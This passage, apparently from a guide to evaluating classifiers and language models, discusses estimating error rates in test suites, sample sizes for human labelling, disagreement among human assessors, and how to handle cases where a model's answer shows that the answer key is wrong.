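The first plan gives a precise but wrong answer. It would be almost right if the classifier's errors were unrelated to the label errors, because very few of the classifier's mistakes would then pass the tests. But the tester can't know whether the errors are unrelated without checking some of the passes.

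In the third plan, people find about eight mistakes among the 500 passes, which corresponds to about 150 among all 9,852. Even if they found none, there could still be hidden mistakes. As a rule of thumb, when n random checks find no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 500 checks that is 0.6%, or about 59 hidden mistakes.

The number of labels needed depends on the precision the tester wants, and hardly at all on the size of the suite. To estimate an error rate of about 2.5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, people need to label roughly 930 randomly chosen inputs. The people in Byun and colleagues' study took about two seconds to check each image, so labelling that many simple pictures would take about half an hour.

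In *Reducing the Cost of Test Data Labelling for Deep-Learning Systems* (Wu, 2024), a model labels the images that are easy for it and passes the difficult ones to people. On seven datasets, this produced labels that were up to 99% accurate with less human work than other methods required. However, nobody checks the images on which the model is confidently wrong, and if the classifier under test learned from similar data, it may make the same mistakes. A tester who uses this method should therefore have people label a random sample of the "easy" images too.

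### When people disagree

People also mislabel images, although we have assumed so far that their labels are correct. If they mislabel as many images as the classifier does, about half of the apparent failures are human errors. The d/2 bound also applies to people. If two assessors give different labels for 10% of the images, at least one of them is wrong on 5% or more, unless some of the images have no single correct label.

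Dorner and colleagues point out that the limit on how many expert labels a judge can save also applies to human judges. If the majority vote of paid online workers is less accurate than the tested model, even an unlimited number of their labels can at most halve the number of expert labels the tester needs.

For some tasks, people agree so little that a model's "errors" are hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, where 1 is complete agreement. On a set of technical questions with three possible grades, the best language model scored 0.62 and people scored 0.56. On another set, where the task was to pick the better of two answers, the best model scored 0.75 and people scored 0.92. The models had room to improve on the second task, but on the first, any remaining disagreement with the reference grades may come as much from the graders as from the model.

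A tester can ask a third person to decide each disputed case, or leave the disputed cases out and report how many there were. Leaving them out probably removes many of the hardest inputs, and not reporting the omission makes the result look more certain than it is. Majority votes also fail when people share a misunderstanding, such as one about which pages are letters and which are memos.

### When the tested model corrects the key

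When a model's answer differs from the answer key, the key can be wrong. This was true of some of the wine questions that every model in Khudov's evaluation failed. Suppose a model answers 50 difficult physics calculations, and 45 of its final answers match the official ones. Experts re-examine the other five and find that the model was right on three of them and the official solutions contained errors.

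With only 50 questions, these three corrections change the result considerably, raising the score from 45 to 48 and cutting the failures from five to two. Even the corrected score is compatible with a true accuracy of anywhere from about 86% to more than 99%.

Accepting such corrections is different from letting the model label its own test, because another physicist can verify an error in a calculation step by step, without trusting the model that found it. The model's answer alone would not be enough, however high its confidence.

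Re-examining only the answers that differ from the key can still favour the model, because corrections to the key can then turn failures into passes but not the reverse. If the model and the human solution contain the same error, nobody looks at the question again. A shared error is unlikely in a long calculation with a specific final answer, unless the model learned the official solution in training. It is much more likely on a multiple-choice test, where only a few wrong answers are possible. For such tests, experts should also re-examine a random sample of the questions that the model appeared to get right.
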